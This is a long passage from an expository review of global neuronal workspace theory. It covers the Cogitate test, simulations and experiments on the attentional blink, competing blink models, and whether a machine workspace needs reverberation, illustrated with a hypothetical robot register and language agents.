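An insensitive method probably doesn't explain the missing response, because the same analysis detected the predicted double response at ten electrodes in visual areas. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 review, points out that the prefrontal electrodes also responded strongly when the same pictures appeared. Ignition is supposed to involve a large part of the workspace, so 655 electrodes should have had a good chance of detecting it. The MEG results were less clear. They showed something like the double response in one frontal region, the anterior cingulate cortex, but this depended on the analysis settings, and the signal might have come from further back in the brain.

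The results fit the first half of the prediction better. Prefrontal activity distinguished faces from objects for only 0.2 to 0.4 seconds, even when the picture stayed on the screen much longer. This resembles a brief ignition of fixed length, and suggests that people can go on seeing a picture without continuous prefrontal activity representing it. Visual areas carried this information for about as long as the picture was shown, but the picture kept driving those areas during that time, so their activity may not have been reverberation.

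The Cogitate researchers did not declare either theory refuted, and according to the review, supporters of the workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data. One possible defence is that the empty screen never entered the workspace, because participants were looking for particular target pictures and the disappearance did not matter to them. But if silent storage preserves the percept until the next ignition, then without an ignition when the picture disappears, the theory cannot explain why people stop seeing it.

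Supporters could avoid this problem by locating the update in parietal or higher visual areas, which also belong to the workspace but were not part of this test. Ferrante and colleagues expected that theorists might change their claims about the brain in this way while keeping the theory's computational core. Supporters could also say that continued seeing depends on activity in visual areas and that the prefrontal cortex is needed only when new content arrives. That would bring the theory closer to its rivals, which explain conscious vision by activity at the back of the brain.

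## Shutting out rivals: the attentional blink

Letters or words flash one after another in the same place on a screen, about ten a second, and the person watching has to report two of them. People usually report the first target, T1, but often miss the second, T2, if it follows 200 to 500 milliseconds later. Psychologists call this failure the attentional blink. People rarely miss the same T2 when they can ignore T1. The blink is useful for studying competition because people miss T2 because they are still busy with T1, not because T2 is especially faint.

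Any explanation should also account for why the blink is much weaker when T2 comes last in the stream, with no later item to mask it. And if T2 comes directly after T1, about 100 milliseconds later, people report it almost as well as if there had been no T1. Researchers call this lag-1 sparing because they count the lag between targets by position in the stream. It is hard to explain if T1 simply blocks whatever follows.

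### Two targets in one network

Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux simulated the blink with their network of eight columns, in which each target has its own column in every area. They left out the stream of distractors. They stimulated the thalamic neurons for T1 with a 40-millisecond current, and those for T2 with a similar current 0 to 400 milliseconds later. They argue that masking matters in human experiments because it cuts T2's activity to a short pulse, so a short pulse can stand in for a masked word.

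T1 ignited the network as usual, and its columns in C and D, the only areas where the two targets compete, inhibited T2's columns. Whether T2 also ignited the network depended on when it arrived. In one simulated trial, T2 came 150 milliseconds after T1. It produced a normal first burst in A2 and B2, but inhibition stopped its activity from spreading further, so no top-down signals came back and the second peak never appeared. In another trial, T2 came 250 milliseconds after T1, when T1's activity had decayed, and it ignited the network much as T1 had. A T2 that arrived at the same time as T1 could also set off sustained firing.

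T2's peak firing rate in the lower areas was the same at every delay. In C and D, it dipped at intermediate delays, and Dehaene and colleagues treated the rate in these two areas as a stand-in for report. Fast rhythms in the 200 milliseconds after T2 also weakened during the blink, as did the correlation between distant neurons that code T2.

Competition and maintenance both contribute to this result. Inhibition between the columns in C and D keeps T2 out, but it acts within a few milliseconds and lasts only while T1's neurons fire. If they stopped firing when T1's 40-millisecond stimulus ended, the inhibition would soon end too, and it would not block a T2 two or three positions later in the stream. Reverberation prolongs the inhibition by keeping T1's neurons firing for a few hundred milliseconds.

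The blink in this network therefore lasts roughly as long as T1's ignition. Dehaene and colleagues cite brain scans in which the activity that T1 evoked in parietal, frontal and cingulate areas predicted the size of the blink. This fits their account, but on almost any theory, a T1 that is harder to process would probably cause both more activity and a larger blink. In her thesis, Sergent mentions studies of patients with brain damage, which suggest that a region where the temporal and parietal lobes meet helps to end the blink by redirecting attention to T2. The network has no such mechanism, and T1 leaves the workspace only because its neurons adapt.

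### Cutting the loops at a short delay

To test whether the blink depends on the top-down connections, Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux set the delay to 100 milliseconds, at which the intact network normally blinks. They then removed the top-down connections, halved their strength, or kept only those between neighbouring areas. They report, without showing the data, that in all three cases T2's activity reached areas C and D and the blink did not occur. They conclude that the long-distance connections are critical.

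The complete cut supports a weaker claim, because T2's activity can reach areas C and D without T2 igniting the network. Dehaene and Changeux later found that no stimulus produces a second peak in this network without any top-down connections, so T1 could not have ignited it either. If report requires ignition, as the hypothesis holds, a network without these loops misses both targets rather than recovering from the blink.

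The two milder changes could be more informative. If T1 and T2 both ignited with half-strength connections, the blink would depend on the strength of the loops in a way that seeing does not. If T1 no longer ignited, the milder changes would add nothing to what the complete cut showed. We cannot tell which happened from the paper's single sentence on these results.

The loops in this network still contribute to competition, though indirectly, since T1 no longer keeps T2 out of the higher areas after the loops are cut. A cleaner experiment would cut the loops but inject current to keep T1's neurons in C and D firing. The local inhibitory connections would remain intact, so T2 should stay out of those areas for as long as the current lasted.

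### Seen or missed

When the delay was held constant, the simulated firing in the higher areas fell into two groups across trials, as it later did with a single stimulus near the threshold. Dehaene and colleagues therefore predicted that the smooth dip in people's average performance comes from averaging trials with full access to T2 and trials with none.

Sergent and Dehaene (2004) tested this in *Is Consciousness a Gradual Phenomenon?* by asking people to rate how clearly they saw T2. Earlier experiments had mostly asked people to choose between possible answers, which doesn't reveal how visible the target was. Ten French speakers watched a stream of four-letter strings, one every 86 milliseconds. T1 was XOOX or OXXO, and T2 was a number word such as CINQ or HUIT, or an empty screen. About a fifth of a second after T2 appeared, a scale replaced the stream, and participants moved a cursor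 along it from "not seen" to "maximal visibility" in steps of 5 per cent. They then reported T1. Asking about T2 so soon made it unlikely that they had seen the word and forgotten it.

Average visibility was 73 per cent when T2 came 86 milliseconds after T1, fell to 51.5 per cent at 258 milliseconds, and rose to 80 per cent at 688 milliseconds. At 258 milliseconds, 21.7 per cent of the ratings were at the very bottom of the scale and 21.4 per cent at the very top. A mixture of the ratings for clearly visible words and for absent words accounted for more than 91 per cent of the variation in the ratings at every shorter lag. Participants rated T2 as more visible at all lags when they could ignore T1.

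The 2003 paper's summary of the same experiment is that, at the peak of the blink, people fully perceived T2 on about half the trials, did not see it at all on the other half, and almost never chose intermediate positions. This summary is too simple, because over half the ratings were at neither end of the scale. Much of the spread reflects how people use such scales, since even at the longest lag only 49.3 per cent of ratings were at the very top.

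But a simple mixture of seen and unseen words doesn't fully explain the ratings. The average rating for absent words was 7 per cent, so an average of 51.5 per cent would require about 61 per cent of the words to look as clear as those at the longest lag. About 30 per cent of the ratings should then have been at the very top, but only 21.4 per cent were. Some of the words that people saw during the blink probably looked a little less clear than usual, so the blink may have a small graded effect on seen words in addition to the real split between seen and unseen ones.

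Two groups of ratings could also appear if some participants nearly always saw T2 and others nearly always missed it. This is unlikely, because Sergent's thesis plots the ratings of six people from a later blink experiment, and both groups of ratings appear within individual participants.

Sergent and Dehaene also checked whether people prefer the ends of a scale. They showed ten other people a single number word for 14 to 86 milliseconds, followed by a mask. The ratings formed one peak, which moved gradually up the scale as the word was shown for longer. A third experiment varied both the lag and the duration of T2. When T2 lasted 57 milliseconds and came during the blink, the ratings peaked at 0 and about 65 per cent. When it came after the blink, the peak at 0 was much smaller. The lag thus mainly affected how often people saw the word, and the duration affected how clearly they saw it.

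The best answer so far to whether access is all-or-none or graded is that entry to the workspace is all-or-none, but what enters can contain more or less detail. With longer durations, participants reported seeing a few features, then single letters, then the whole word.

The second experiment is still hard to reconcile with the simulation, in which a brief stimulus presented alone either ignites the network or doesn't. Very short words should therefore have produced two groups of ratings even without a T1. Sergent and Dehaene point to a possible jump in visibility between 29 and 43 milliseconds and call for finer measurements. Sergent's thesis reports a later masking experiment that varied the interval between a digit and its mask and did find separate groups of seen and unseen trials. The two experiments used different kinds of mask, so whether a short stimulus has an all-or-none threshold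 may depend on how the mask interferes with it.

### How far an unseen word gets

The brain still does much of its usual processing of a word that people miss during the blink. Electrical recordings by Vogel, Luck and Shapiro, which the 2003 simulation aimed to explain, show that the blink leaves two early visual waves intact, along with a later one related to the word's meaning. It suppresses the P300, an even later wave that they link to updating working memory. In brain scans, unseen pictures of houses likewise activated an area specialised for places, but not the usual parietal and frontal areas.

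Sergent, Baillet and Dehaene compared the electrical responses to seen and unseen T2 words, sorting trials by participants' visibility ratings. The early responses were the same. Responses began to differ between 180 and 270 milliseconds after the word appeared, diverging rapidly towards the end of that range, and several later responses occurred only for seen words. Whether T2 reached this late stage seemed to depend on how long T1 occupied it.

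In the simulation, too, the first wave is preserved and the late response can fail. The simulation can also explain why some monkey recordings found slightly stronger early activity for stimuli that the animal went on to report. When Dehaene and colleagues sorted simulated trials by whether T2 had activated area D, the first peak in B2 was also slightly higher on the successful trials. A stronger first burst makes ignition more likely, so sorting trials by outcome selects those with stronger bursts. The early difference therefore need not mean that access has already begun.

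However, none of this shows that reverberation causes the late response. Chun and Potter proposed in 1995 that a fast first stage identifies many items and a slower second stage can handle only one at a time. Any model of that type predicts a late divergence. The recordings show where T2 fails, but not what keeps the second stage busy.

### When a thought comes first

In the blink, an earlier stimulus keeps T2 out of the workspace. Dehaene and Changeux found that the network's own activity can also keep a stimulus out. They picked a moment when the first representation ignited without a stimulus and replayed it, adding a stimulus for the second representation at various times.

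A stimulus that arrived during the spontaneous ignition produced only the first wave, which passed through A2 and B2 and sometimes reached C2 and D2. A stimulus that arrived earlier or later ignited the network normally. If it arrived just before the spontaneous ignition was due, it prevented that ignition. Spontaneous and stimulus-evoked ignition can therefore each block the other, depending on which establishes itself first.

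Dehaene and Changeux offer this as a model of inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in a mental task fail to notice something obvious but irrelevant in front of them, as when someone deep in thought walks into a parking meter. They predict that the distracting thought will produce strong frontal and parietal activity before the object appears, and that the response to the object will be correspondingly weaker. When they wrote, only one brain-scanning study directly supported the second prediction.

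The simulation explains why people miss a brief flash better than it explains why they miss an object that stays in view. People can fail to notice something that stays in the centre of their vision for a long time, but a spontaneous ignition lasts only 200 to 300 milliseconds, and a stimulus still present when the ignition ends should then ignite the network. At higher vigilance the network ignites repeatedly, which could keep a stimulus out for longer, and the 2003 paper mentions unpublished simulations in which this happened. But each ignition leaves its own neurons adapted, while a lasting stimulus keeps driving the others. A person presumably needs something that renews the same train of thought to stay absorbed in a task for many seconds, and the network has no tasks.

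People who listen to music or think about their holidays during the experiment miss T2 less often. If stray thoughts occupied the workspace as the simulated ones do, they should make people miss T2 more often. Supporters of the workspace account could reply that distracted people put less effort into T1, so T1 occupies the workspace for less time. That is plausible, but the simulation cannot test it because the network processes every T1 in the same way.

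### Blinks from other causes

Bowman and Wyble, in *Modelling the Attentional Blink*, attribute the blink to the time it takes to store T1. Their model distinguishes types from tokens. A type is knowledge of what an item is, for example that it is the letter K. A token is a compact record in working memory that the item occurred at a certain point in the sequence. Their network identifies many items in parallel but can bind only one token at a time to its item, which takes hundreds of milliseconds.

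When a target becomes active, it triggers a 50-millisecond pulse of excitation that strengthens every item present. Masked items are weak and usually need this pulse to obtain a token. While the network binds the first target to a token, it suppresses the pulse, which protects that target from interference. Active items also inhibit each other. A masked second target that arrives during this period stays weak, and its trace may fade before the next token is available.

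People's blink is smaller if a blank replaces the item after T1. Bowman and Wyble's model accounts for this because an unmasked T1 has a stronger trace, so binding finishes sooner. The 2003 spiking network has no obvious way to produce the effect. In that network, a brief stimulus causes an ignition of roughly fixed length, so a clearer T1 should keep T2 out for just as long.

The token model also has loops, because each token includes a unit that excites itself and stays on once binding is complete. When T1's unit switches on, it ends the binding and releases the remaining tokens, so T2 can enter, unlike in the 2003 network, where T1's sustained firing blocks it. A system can therefore keep a lasting record of one item while it admits the next.

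Nieuwenhuis and colleagues proposed a chemical cause for the blink in 2005. The locus coeruleus, a small group of neurons in the brainstem, supplies much of the brain with noradrenaline, which makes other neurons more responsive. Madl and Franklin's *A LIDA-based Model of the Attentional Blink* describes recordings from monkeys in which these neurons fired strongly after a target and then inhibited themselves, leaving them less active than usual for a while. Distractors had little effect on them. On this account, T1 gets a burst of noradrenaline and T2 arrives during the shortage that follows. The neurons respond less sharply when a monkey is not concentrating, which could explain why distracted people show less of an attentional blink.

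The spiking network indicates that such a shortage would be enough to keep T2 out. Its vigilance current, which includes the effect of noradrenaline, stays constant during each simulation. If T1 instead weakened this current for a few hundred milliseconds to a level at which no stimulus causes ignition, T2 would fail to ignite the network even without inhibition from T1. T1 could therefore keep T2 out without the long loops, although T2 would still need them to ignite.

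Silverstein and Lansner's 2011 simulation stays closer to the workspace account. They modelled a patch of cortex that stores items as attractors, patterns of activity that complete and sustain themselves, and presented a series of items 100 milliseconds apart. An item counted as recognised if its pattern became active, and active patterns competed through inhibition. Strengthening and prolonging that inhibition lengthened the blink, as benzodiazepine sedatives do in people. The result supports sustained activity combined with inhibition as a cause of the blink, but because the model includes only one patch of cortex, it also suggests that loops between distant areas may be unnecessary.

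### A workspace in software

The LIDA model, a software architecture based on Baars's global workspace, belongs to the same family of theories as the neuronal workspace. It succeeded IDA, a program that negotiated postings with sailors. In LIDA, small programs called attention codelets look for particular kinds of content and assemble what they find into coalitions. In each cycle the most active coalition wins, and the system broadcasts its content to the other modules.

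Madl and Franklin gave a LIDA agent a stream of photographs, one every 107 milliseconds, and had it report two vehicles among faces. One codelet looked for vehicles and another for faces. A coalition's activity depended on how conspicuous its contents were, how well they matched what the codelet was looking for, how useful the codelet had been, random noise, and a general attention signal. This signal rose after a target and then fell below its normal level, following a curve taken from recordings of the locus coeruleus.

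When one face came between the two vehicles, the attention signal was low by the time the second vehicle arrived. The coalition of faces had started earlier, when the signal was still high, so it could win the cycle, and the agent then failed to report the second vehicle. With three faces in between, the signal had recovered, and the agent reported both vehicles about as well as when one directly followed the other.

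LIDA can therefore have a workspace, a competition and a blink without simulated neurons keeping each other active. But its blink is weak evidence about the cause of the human one, because Madl and Franklin set the time course by hand, tested only three lags, and call their report preliminary. LIDA also misses T2 for a different reason than the spiking network does. LIDA broadcasts distractors in place of T2 after it has already broadcast T1, whereas in the spiking network T1 still occupies the workspace and keeps T2 out. People do sometimes report the item after T2 when they miss T2, which fits LIDA's mechanism.

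### The target that slips through

Lag-1 sparing separates these explanations better than the blink does, because the models explain it differently. Showing several targets in immediate succession is an even harder test. People have accurately reported as many as four in a row, including targets that appeared at times when they would probably have missed a single T2 that followed a distractor.

| What keeps T2 out | T2 about 100 ms after T1 | Four targets in a row |
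|---|---|---|
| Inhibition from T1's sustained firing (2003 simulation) | Network misses it | The first should exclude the rest |
| Binding of T1's token | Network reports it, since it shares T1's token | The later ones arrive too late to share |
| Shortage of noradrenaline | Arrives before the shortage | The later ones should fail |
| A gate that a distractor closes | Arrives while the gate is open | No distractor closes the gate |
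| Low attention signal and a rival coalition (LIDA) | Agent reports it, since it joins T1's coalition | Same explanation, not simulated |

In the 2003 network, a T2 that arrives together with T1 can enter the workspace, because T1's sustained firing has not yet begun. But the blink is already present when T2 arrives 100 milliseconds after T1, while the participants who rated number words still gave T2 an average visibility of 73 per cent at 86 milliseconds. Dehaene and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated blink differs from the human one in its onset and duration. They attribute this partly to the network's signal delays, which are based on the monkey's visual system. Delays should be longer in the human brain, where the areas are farther apart.

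Longer delays would help only in the top-down connections. Both targets travel up through the same areas, so T2 reaches area C one lag after T1 however slow the journey is. Slower top-down connections would lengthen the time T1 takes, after it arrives, to start firing steadily and suppress its rival, which might let in a T2 at 100 milliseconds.

Even then, the network would have trouble holding both targets, which people can often do. Its columns for T1 and T2 always compete in areas C and D, so if T2 gets in, T1 will tend to drop out. The published measure is T2's firing, which does not show whether T1 survived when both arrived together. Bowman and Wyble's model and LIDA avoid the problem by letting both targets enter as a single unit. Bowman and Wyble's model attaches them to the same token, and LIDA puts them in the same coalition.

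Human errors support this idea. When T2 directly follows T1, people report T1 less accurately and often confuse the order of the two. Bowman and Wyble's network makes both kinds of error because the targets compete for one token, and a shared token contains little information about their order. Bowman and Wyble also predicted that an easier-to-recognise T2 would reduce accuracy for T1 more. In an experiment with 14 people, using letters that were easy to recognise among digits as T2 did reduce accuracy for T1, but only when T2 directly followed T1.

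The same model implies that sparing depends on the time since T1, not on position in the stream. Bowman and Wyble doubled the speed to 20 items a second, so the second item after T1 came 100 milliseconds after it. In their preliminary data, people reported this item well too, and the blink was deepest at the sixth position, 300 milliseconds after T1. A mechanism that begins a fixed time after T1 would explain this, whether binding, a chemical shortage or reverberation.

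Four targets in a row are harder to explain with any mechanism that T1 alone triggers. Olivers and Meeter's boost and bounce theory of 2008 drops the capacity limit for this reason. In their theory, a target opens a gate to memory and boosts what comes in, and the boost builds slowly enough that the next item benefits too. If that item is a distractor, the system suppresses whatever follows, including T2. If it is another target, the gate stays open. The theory also fits the finding that people who have to report every item in a short stream blink less than those who have to report only two. This finding is surprising if storage causes the blink, because people who report every item have more to store.

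This theory also has difficulties. Madl and Franklin cite experiments in which people still showed a blink, though a smaller one, when no distractor came between the targets, so a distractor cannot be the only thing that closes the gate. The loss of accuracy for T1 at lag 1 is also surprising if memory has room for both targets, although two items so close together in time might interfere with each other before either reaches memory.

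All of these models need something that outlasts the first stimulus, because T2 arrives after T1 has left the screen. In the 2003 simulation it is sustained firing, and in the others it is unfinished storage, a slow chemical change, a closed gate or a falling attention signal. The success with four targets counts against the simplest version of the workspace account, in which the first item to ignite excludes all others until it fades. The result still fits a workspace that holds one content at a time if several items can combine into one content. The spiking network cannot combine them because its two representations inhibit each other in the higher areas.

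## Which jobs a machine workspace must reproduce

Several models produce an attentional blink without neurons that keep each other firing, and the LIDA program has a workspace with no simulated neurons at all. This suggests an argument that a machine could have a workspace without reverberation:

1. A workspace is whatever selects a limited content and makes it available to many processors.
2. Reverberation contributes to this only through three jobs: amplification, maintenance and competition.
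3. A system can do each of these jobs without reverberation.

If these premises are true, a machine workspace needs to do only the jobs involved in selecting and sharing a content, and it can do them without reverberation. There may be fewer than three such jobs.

A chain of stages can hold a signal without feedback, and a simple multiplier can amplify one. But a workspace has to do its jobs together on the same content, so a separate circuit for each is not enough. It helps to imagine one machine that does all of them.

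### A register, a threshold and an arbiter

A hypothetical robot has 20 specialised processors that work in parallel. At each step, any processor can offer a piece of content with a score between 0 and 1 for its strength or urgency. An arbiter finds the highest score. If that score is below 0.5, nothing happens. Otherwise, a register stores a copy of the winning content and broadcasts it to all 20 processors. The register accepts nothing else until something empties it.

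Suppose the camera processor sends "obstacle ahead" with a score of 0.6, and the microphone processor sends "someone is speaking" with a score of 0.55. The register stores "obstacle ahead", and the processors for steering, speech and memory can all read it. The microphone processor still has its result, but no other processor receives it.

This machine has an abrupt threshold. A score of 0.49 leaves the register empty, and 0.51 fills it completely. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) uses such a non-linear jump in workspace activation as an indicator for workspace theory. This machine would show the jump even though none of its activity amplifies itself, so a jump is not evidence of reverberation.

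The Common Model of Cognition, an outline of what many researchers agree a humanlike mind must contain, has a similar design. Its working memory is a hub through which most of the other modules communicate. Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition*, identify this hub with the global workspace. Within each module that has a buffer in working memory, possible contents compete for that buffer, and they treat this competition as the counterpart of ignition. Recurrence comes from repeatedly reading and changing working memory, in cycles that each take about 50 milliseconds in humans.

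However, the Common Model has several buffers, each with its own winner, so working memory can hold several contents at once. In Rosenbloom and colleagues' account, the cycle selects among them. The imagined robot has only one register, so its arbiter does all the selecting.

### Amplification: needed only against noise

In the spiking network, a signal soon dies away unless the loops amplify it. Amplification would achieve nothing in the robot, because its register passes on an exact copy of the content. A content with a score of 0.51 reaches the other processors as clearly as one with 0.99.

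Amplification is useful if signals pick up noise in transit. Suppose a content travels as a signal of 0.2 volts, and the line to the readers adds random noise of about the same size. Amplifying the signal tenfold before it enters the line makes it about ten times as strong as the noise, while amplifying it at the far end doesn't help because the noise is amplified too. A machine with noisy lines therefore needs to amplify signals before sending them, which an ordinary amplifier can do. The same problem can arise in artificial networks whose components add their outputs together in a shared channel, where a weak contribution may get lost among stronger ones.

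A threshold seems useful for a workspace but not part of its definition. Without one, the arbiter would fill the register at every step with the best content available, however poor. That would waste the processors' time, but the machine would still be selecting content and sharing it.

### Maintenance: as long as the slowest reader needs

The register has to hold a content until every processor that needs it has finished. If processor $j$ starts reading $s_j$ steps after the content arrives and needs $n_j$ steps, the minimum holding time is

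$$H = \max_j\,(s_j + n_j).$$

Suppose the steering processor needs 3 steps and the memory processor needs 40, and both start at once. The content must then stay in the workspace for 40 steps. If the speech processor then needs another 10 steps to use both the original content and the result from memory, the content must stay for 50.

A machine workspace must hold its content for as many steps as its readers need, however long each step takes. A reader that needs 40 steps needs 40 whether a step takes a microsecond or a second. The spiking network's 230 milliseconds of activity would therefore be far too long for a fast machine and too short for a slow one. It would be better to convert that figure into the Common Model's 50-millisecond cycles, which gives between four and five cycles. This is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from unrelated models.

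The processors could also copy the content into their own memories in a single step, and the register could then take a new content at the next step. The processors would then have to maintain the content themselves, and they would no longer work on the same content at the same time. The memory processor might still be storing the obstacle while the steering processor has moved on to the thirtieth content after it. This would be adequate for announcements, but not for tasks in which several processors have to work on one problem together.

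The longer the register holds a content, the more inputs the robot misses. If each input lasts 5 steps and the register stays full for 40, a second input that arrives within 35 steps of the first will be gone before the register opens. The robot therefore has an attentional blink, even without reverberation. A queue in front of the register would turn most of these misses into delays, so a machine can also have a workspace without a blink.

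### Competition: needed if capacity is limited

If the register holds only one content and two processors each offer one at the same step, the system must select one of them. Competition therefore follows from limited capacity, but not everyone thinks limited capacity belongs in the definition of a workspace.

In *A Case for AI Consciousness*, the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024) ask what would happen if a person's working memory grew from about seven items to ten thousand. They think the person would still be conscious, and of much more, so they conclude that a workspace can be of any size. They still require contents to compete for entry through a bottleneck. These two views are compatible because a workspace can hold many items even if only a few can enter at a time.

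They illustrate their conditions with a language agent, a program that uses a language model to reason and plan, and stores its observations, beliefs and plans as text. One module handles perception, another handles beliefs, and a third handles desires and plans. A "competition function" periodically selects 50 items that may enter the central workspace. Ten are always the most salient perceptions, and the other 40 are the beliefs, desires and plans with the highest combined score for importance, relevance and recency.

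If nothing ever left this workspace, it could hold 5,000 items after 100 rounds. Each module would then have to choose what to work on, so items would compete for selection by each module instead of for entry to the workspace. Different modules might choose different items, and the workspace would no longer ensure that they worked on the same things. This is a good reason to keep limited capacity in the definition. Without it, the definition also has trouble excluding the bloodstream.

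Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also require the contents of the workspace to influence what enters next. For example, a robot looking for its charger should give a higher score to anything that resembles a charger. This requires a connection from the register back to the processors that supply it, forming a loop. But the register holds its content even when no signal travels around the loop. A machine workspace may therefore need connections in both directions even if it doesn't need reverberation.

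### Is access the same thing as ignition?

The premise that a workspace is defined by what it does conflicts with some statements of the neuronal theory. In 2020, Mashour and co-workers, including Dehaene and Changeux, described ignition as the "sudden, coherent, and exclusive activation of a subset of workspace neurons". If conscious access is identical to this state, the robot has no access, however well its register works. Similarly, someone who defines a heart as a certain kind of muscle will say that a patient with a mechanical pump has no heart.

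An ignited state explains why people can report something only because it makes the content available to the systems that produce reports. Without that effect, it would be a burst of strong activity with no connection to access. Dehaene and Naccache warn against reducing consciousness to neural properties for the same reason. Even so, access in people may always take the form of ignition, while other systems may achieve it in other ways.

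The theory's statements are compatible with both readings. In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, Albantakis (2025) reports that Birch distinguished two interpretations in 2022. On the cautious one, a broadcast network is sufficient for consciousness in healthy adults, and nothing follows about other systems. On the ambitious one, competition for a workspace and global broadcast are evidence of consciousness in any system. Albantakis also reports that Dehaene, Lau and Kouider proposed a functional definition in 2017 that could in principle extend to machines, while leaving open whether such machines would have experiences. Dehaene has therefore supported a functional account of access, even though his simulations describe a neural one.

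Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini defend the functional reading by listing four benefits of a workspace: it sorts important information from unimportant, keeps a system's picture of the world coherent, coordinates the system's modules and helps it correct errors. They see no reason why any of these should require the particular non-linear activation of neurons that occurs in ignition. Ignition does give all parts of the brain the same yes-or-no decision about a borderline stimulus, which could be a reason to require it, but the robot gets the same benefit from a single register that is either full or empty for all processors at once.

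### Mutual revision, a possible fourth job

The list of jobs may be incomplete. Maia and Cleeremans (2005), in *Consciousness*, argue that loops let the brain reach a single interpretation that fits both the input and what it already knows, a process they call global constraint satisfaction. Lower areas detect local features, higher areas interpret the whole scene, and signals from the higher areas change what the lower areas represent. This differs from amplification because those signals can replace a lower area's initial representation instead of strengthening it.

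Suppose someone has written the word CAT carelessly, so that the middle letter looks slightly more like an H. The letter processor favours H over A by 60 to 40. The word processor favours A by 19 to 1, because CAT is a word and CHT isn't. Combining the two gives a probability of about 93 per cent for A. If signals only travel upwards, the word processor identifies the word as CAT, but the letter processor continues to favour H. Any other system that relies on the letter processor, such as one that copies the letters by hand, will probably make a mistake unless a signal from the word processor corrects the letter processor.

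If a network did this, mutual revision would count as a job of its loops. The spiking network cannot show it, because its higher areas hold no information that could correct a lower one. Maia and Cleeremans also point out that the network's top-down influences during the blink are only the remains of activity from the earlier stimulus. In other models, signals from the prefrontal cortex add new information because they represent a task or a focus of attention.

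The evidence that human perception depends on such revision is suggestive. Maia and Cleeremans cite the McGurk effect, in which watching a speaker's lips changes which syllable people hear. But a higher area could produce this effect by combining sight and sound without sending anything back. They also mention an experiment in which magnetic stimulation of MT, a visual area that processes motion, made people see movement unless the experimenters disrupted the primary visual cortex shortly afterwards. This supports a role for signals that return to the primary visual cortex, but those signals might amplify or maintain its activity instead of revising it.

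Mutual revision does not seem to need reverberation either. In the CAT example, one message up and one message back are enough. Harder problems, in which many guesses depend on each other, may take several rounds before the answers stop changing. A machine can run these rounds one after another and store each result, so it needs a return path and enough time, but not self-sustaining activity.

Amplification can interfere with revision. Suppose the unclear letter stands alone, so the word processor has no information to add and sends back the same estimate of 60 to 40. If the letter processor counts this echo as new evidence, its confidence in H rises to 69 per cent, and to 77 per cent after another round. An amplifying loop strengthens a signal this way, but a loop that revises correctly has to discount evidence it has already counted. If the brain's loops do both, they need some way to distinguish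 an echo from a correction, which the workspace simulations don't include.

Whether a machine workspace needs mutual revision depends on how its processors get their information. If they all read the corrected word from the register, it matters little that the letter processor is still wrong. If some read directly from the letter processor, the system can contradict itself. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini require the workspace to make its own contents more coherent, but don't require it to send the results back to every module. They imagine adding a module to a conscious system that can send to the workspace but receive nothing from it, and think the system would remain conscious. This argument appeals to intuition and is less convincing if every sensory module has only a one-way connection.

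Maia and Cleeremans would also question whether the brain has separate processors around a central exchange. They think the many recurrent connections throughout the cortex make strongly isolated modules unlikely. If they are right, revision goes on everywhere all the time, and the robot is a poor model of the brain, though it could still be a workspace in the functional sense.

### A stored copy and an active representation

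Dehaene and Changeux make active firing a condition for conscious access, and a number in a register does not fire. This could matter because, as Maia and Cleeremans explain, much of a network's knowledge lies in the strengths of its connections, where it affects behaviour but no other system can inspect it. For example, most people speak their native language well but can state few of its grammatical rules. The register's content may be hidden from other systems in a similar way.

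A register differs from knowledge in connection strengths and from activity-silent storage because other processors can read it directly. Those two forms of storage have no effect until a signal passes through the connections. The register's content is continuously available to other processors, as a pattern of firing would be, so any processor's next step can depend on it. A file on a disk would be closer to silent storage, since a program has to fetch it first.

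This distinction creates a difficulty for language agents, whose workspace is a list of text items. An item has an effect only when the program includes it in the language model's input. Otherwise it is stored but not active. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini partly address this when they consider whether a workspace must actively maintain its contents. They suggest a "refresh function" that rescores the current items whenever new ones compete for entry and discards those that score too low. Because the score includes recency, old items tend to drop out unless they are important or relevant. The refresh function thus helps remove old contents from the agent's workspace, as spike-rate adaptation does in the spiking network.

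The refresh function controls how long an item stays in the workspace, but it doesn't keep the item active between calls to the language model. That may not affect the agent's behaviour, since no module is running then. It matters only to someone who thinks access requires continuous activity even when nothing is using the item.

A more awkward objection is that registers themselves contain loops. In the fast memory of a computer chip, two small circuits usually hold each bit by driving each other. One keeps the other at 0, which keeps the first at 1, and this continues after the input ends. On a strict reading, that is reverberation, and the robot has only replaced long loops with very short ones.

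Even these loops can be avoided. A light switch stays where someone left it without any loop, and at every moment it determines whether the lamp is on. Twenty lamps wired to one switch would all receive its content. So a system can hold a content actively without reverberation, although most real computers would not be examples. In practice, the argument implies that a machine workspace can do without activity that circulates between distant parts, and that loops inside a single component are an engineering choice.

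### Who requires what

Most researchers who list what a workspace needs leave out ignition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare their four conditions with three earlier lists. Butlin, Long and colleagues compiled one in 2023 as part of a method for assessing whether AI systems are conscious. VanRullen and Kanai published one in 2021 for building a workspace from deep learning networks, and Juliani and colleagues published another in 2022.

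| | Amplification or ignition | Maintenance | Competition | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butlin and co-workers | Not listed | Not listed separately | Limited capacity and selective attention | To all modules |
| VanRullen and Kanai | Not listed | Not listed | Attention ranks competing inputs | To all other modules |
| Juliani and co-workers | Not listed | Yes | Selective attention | Workspace interacts with a changing set of modules |
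| Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini | Not listed | Yes, with manipulation of the content | Bottleneck, with influence from both modules and workspace | To sufficiently many modules |

All four require some form of selection and some contact between the workspace and other modules. Only two explicitly require maintenance, and none requires amplification. This agrees with the robot, in which amplification made no difference and competition followed from the definition. But the agreement is weak evidence, because people who write such lists for machines mostly assume from the start that function is what matters.

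In a later paper, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Butlin and co-workers propose using indicators from several theories to adjust one's confidence that a particular system is conscious. They do not treat their list as a pass-or-fail test, so a machine with selection but little maintenance would count as somewhat closer to a workspace than one with neither.

Others think biological detail matters. Dendritic integration theory, which Aru, Suzuki and Larkum set out in 2020, links consciousness to events in the dendrites of pyramidal neurons, the branches where these cells receive input. Rosenbloom and colleagues leave this theory out of their comparison because their model does not cover such small structures. In 2023, Aru, Larkum and Shine argued that current artificial networks lack features of the connections between thalamus and cortex that researchers have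 linked to awareness in mammals.

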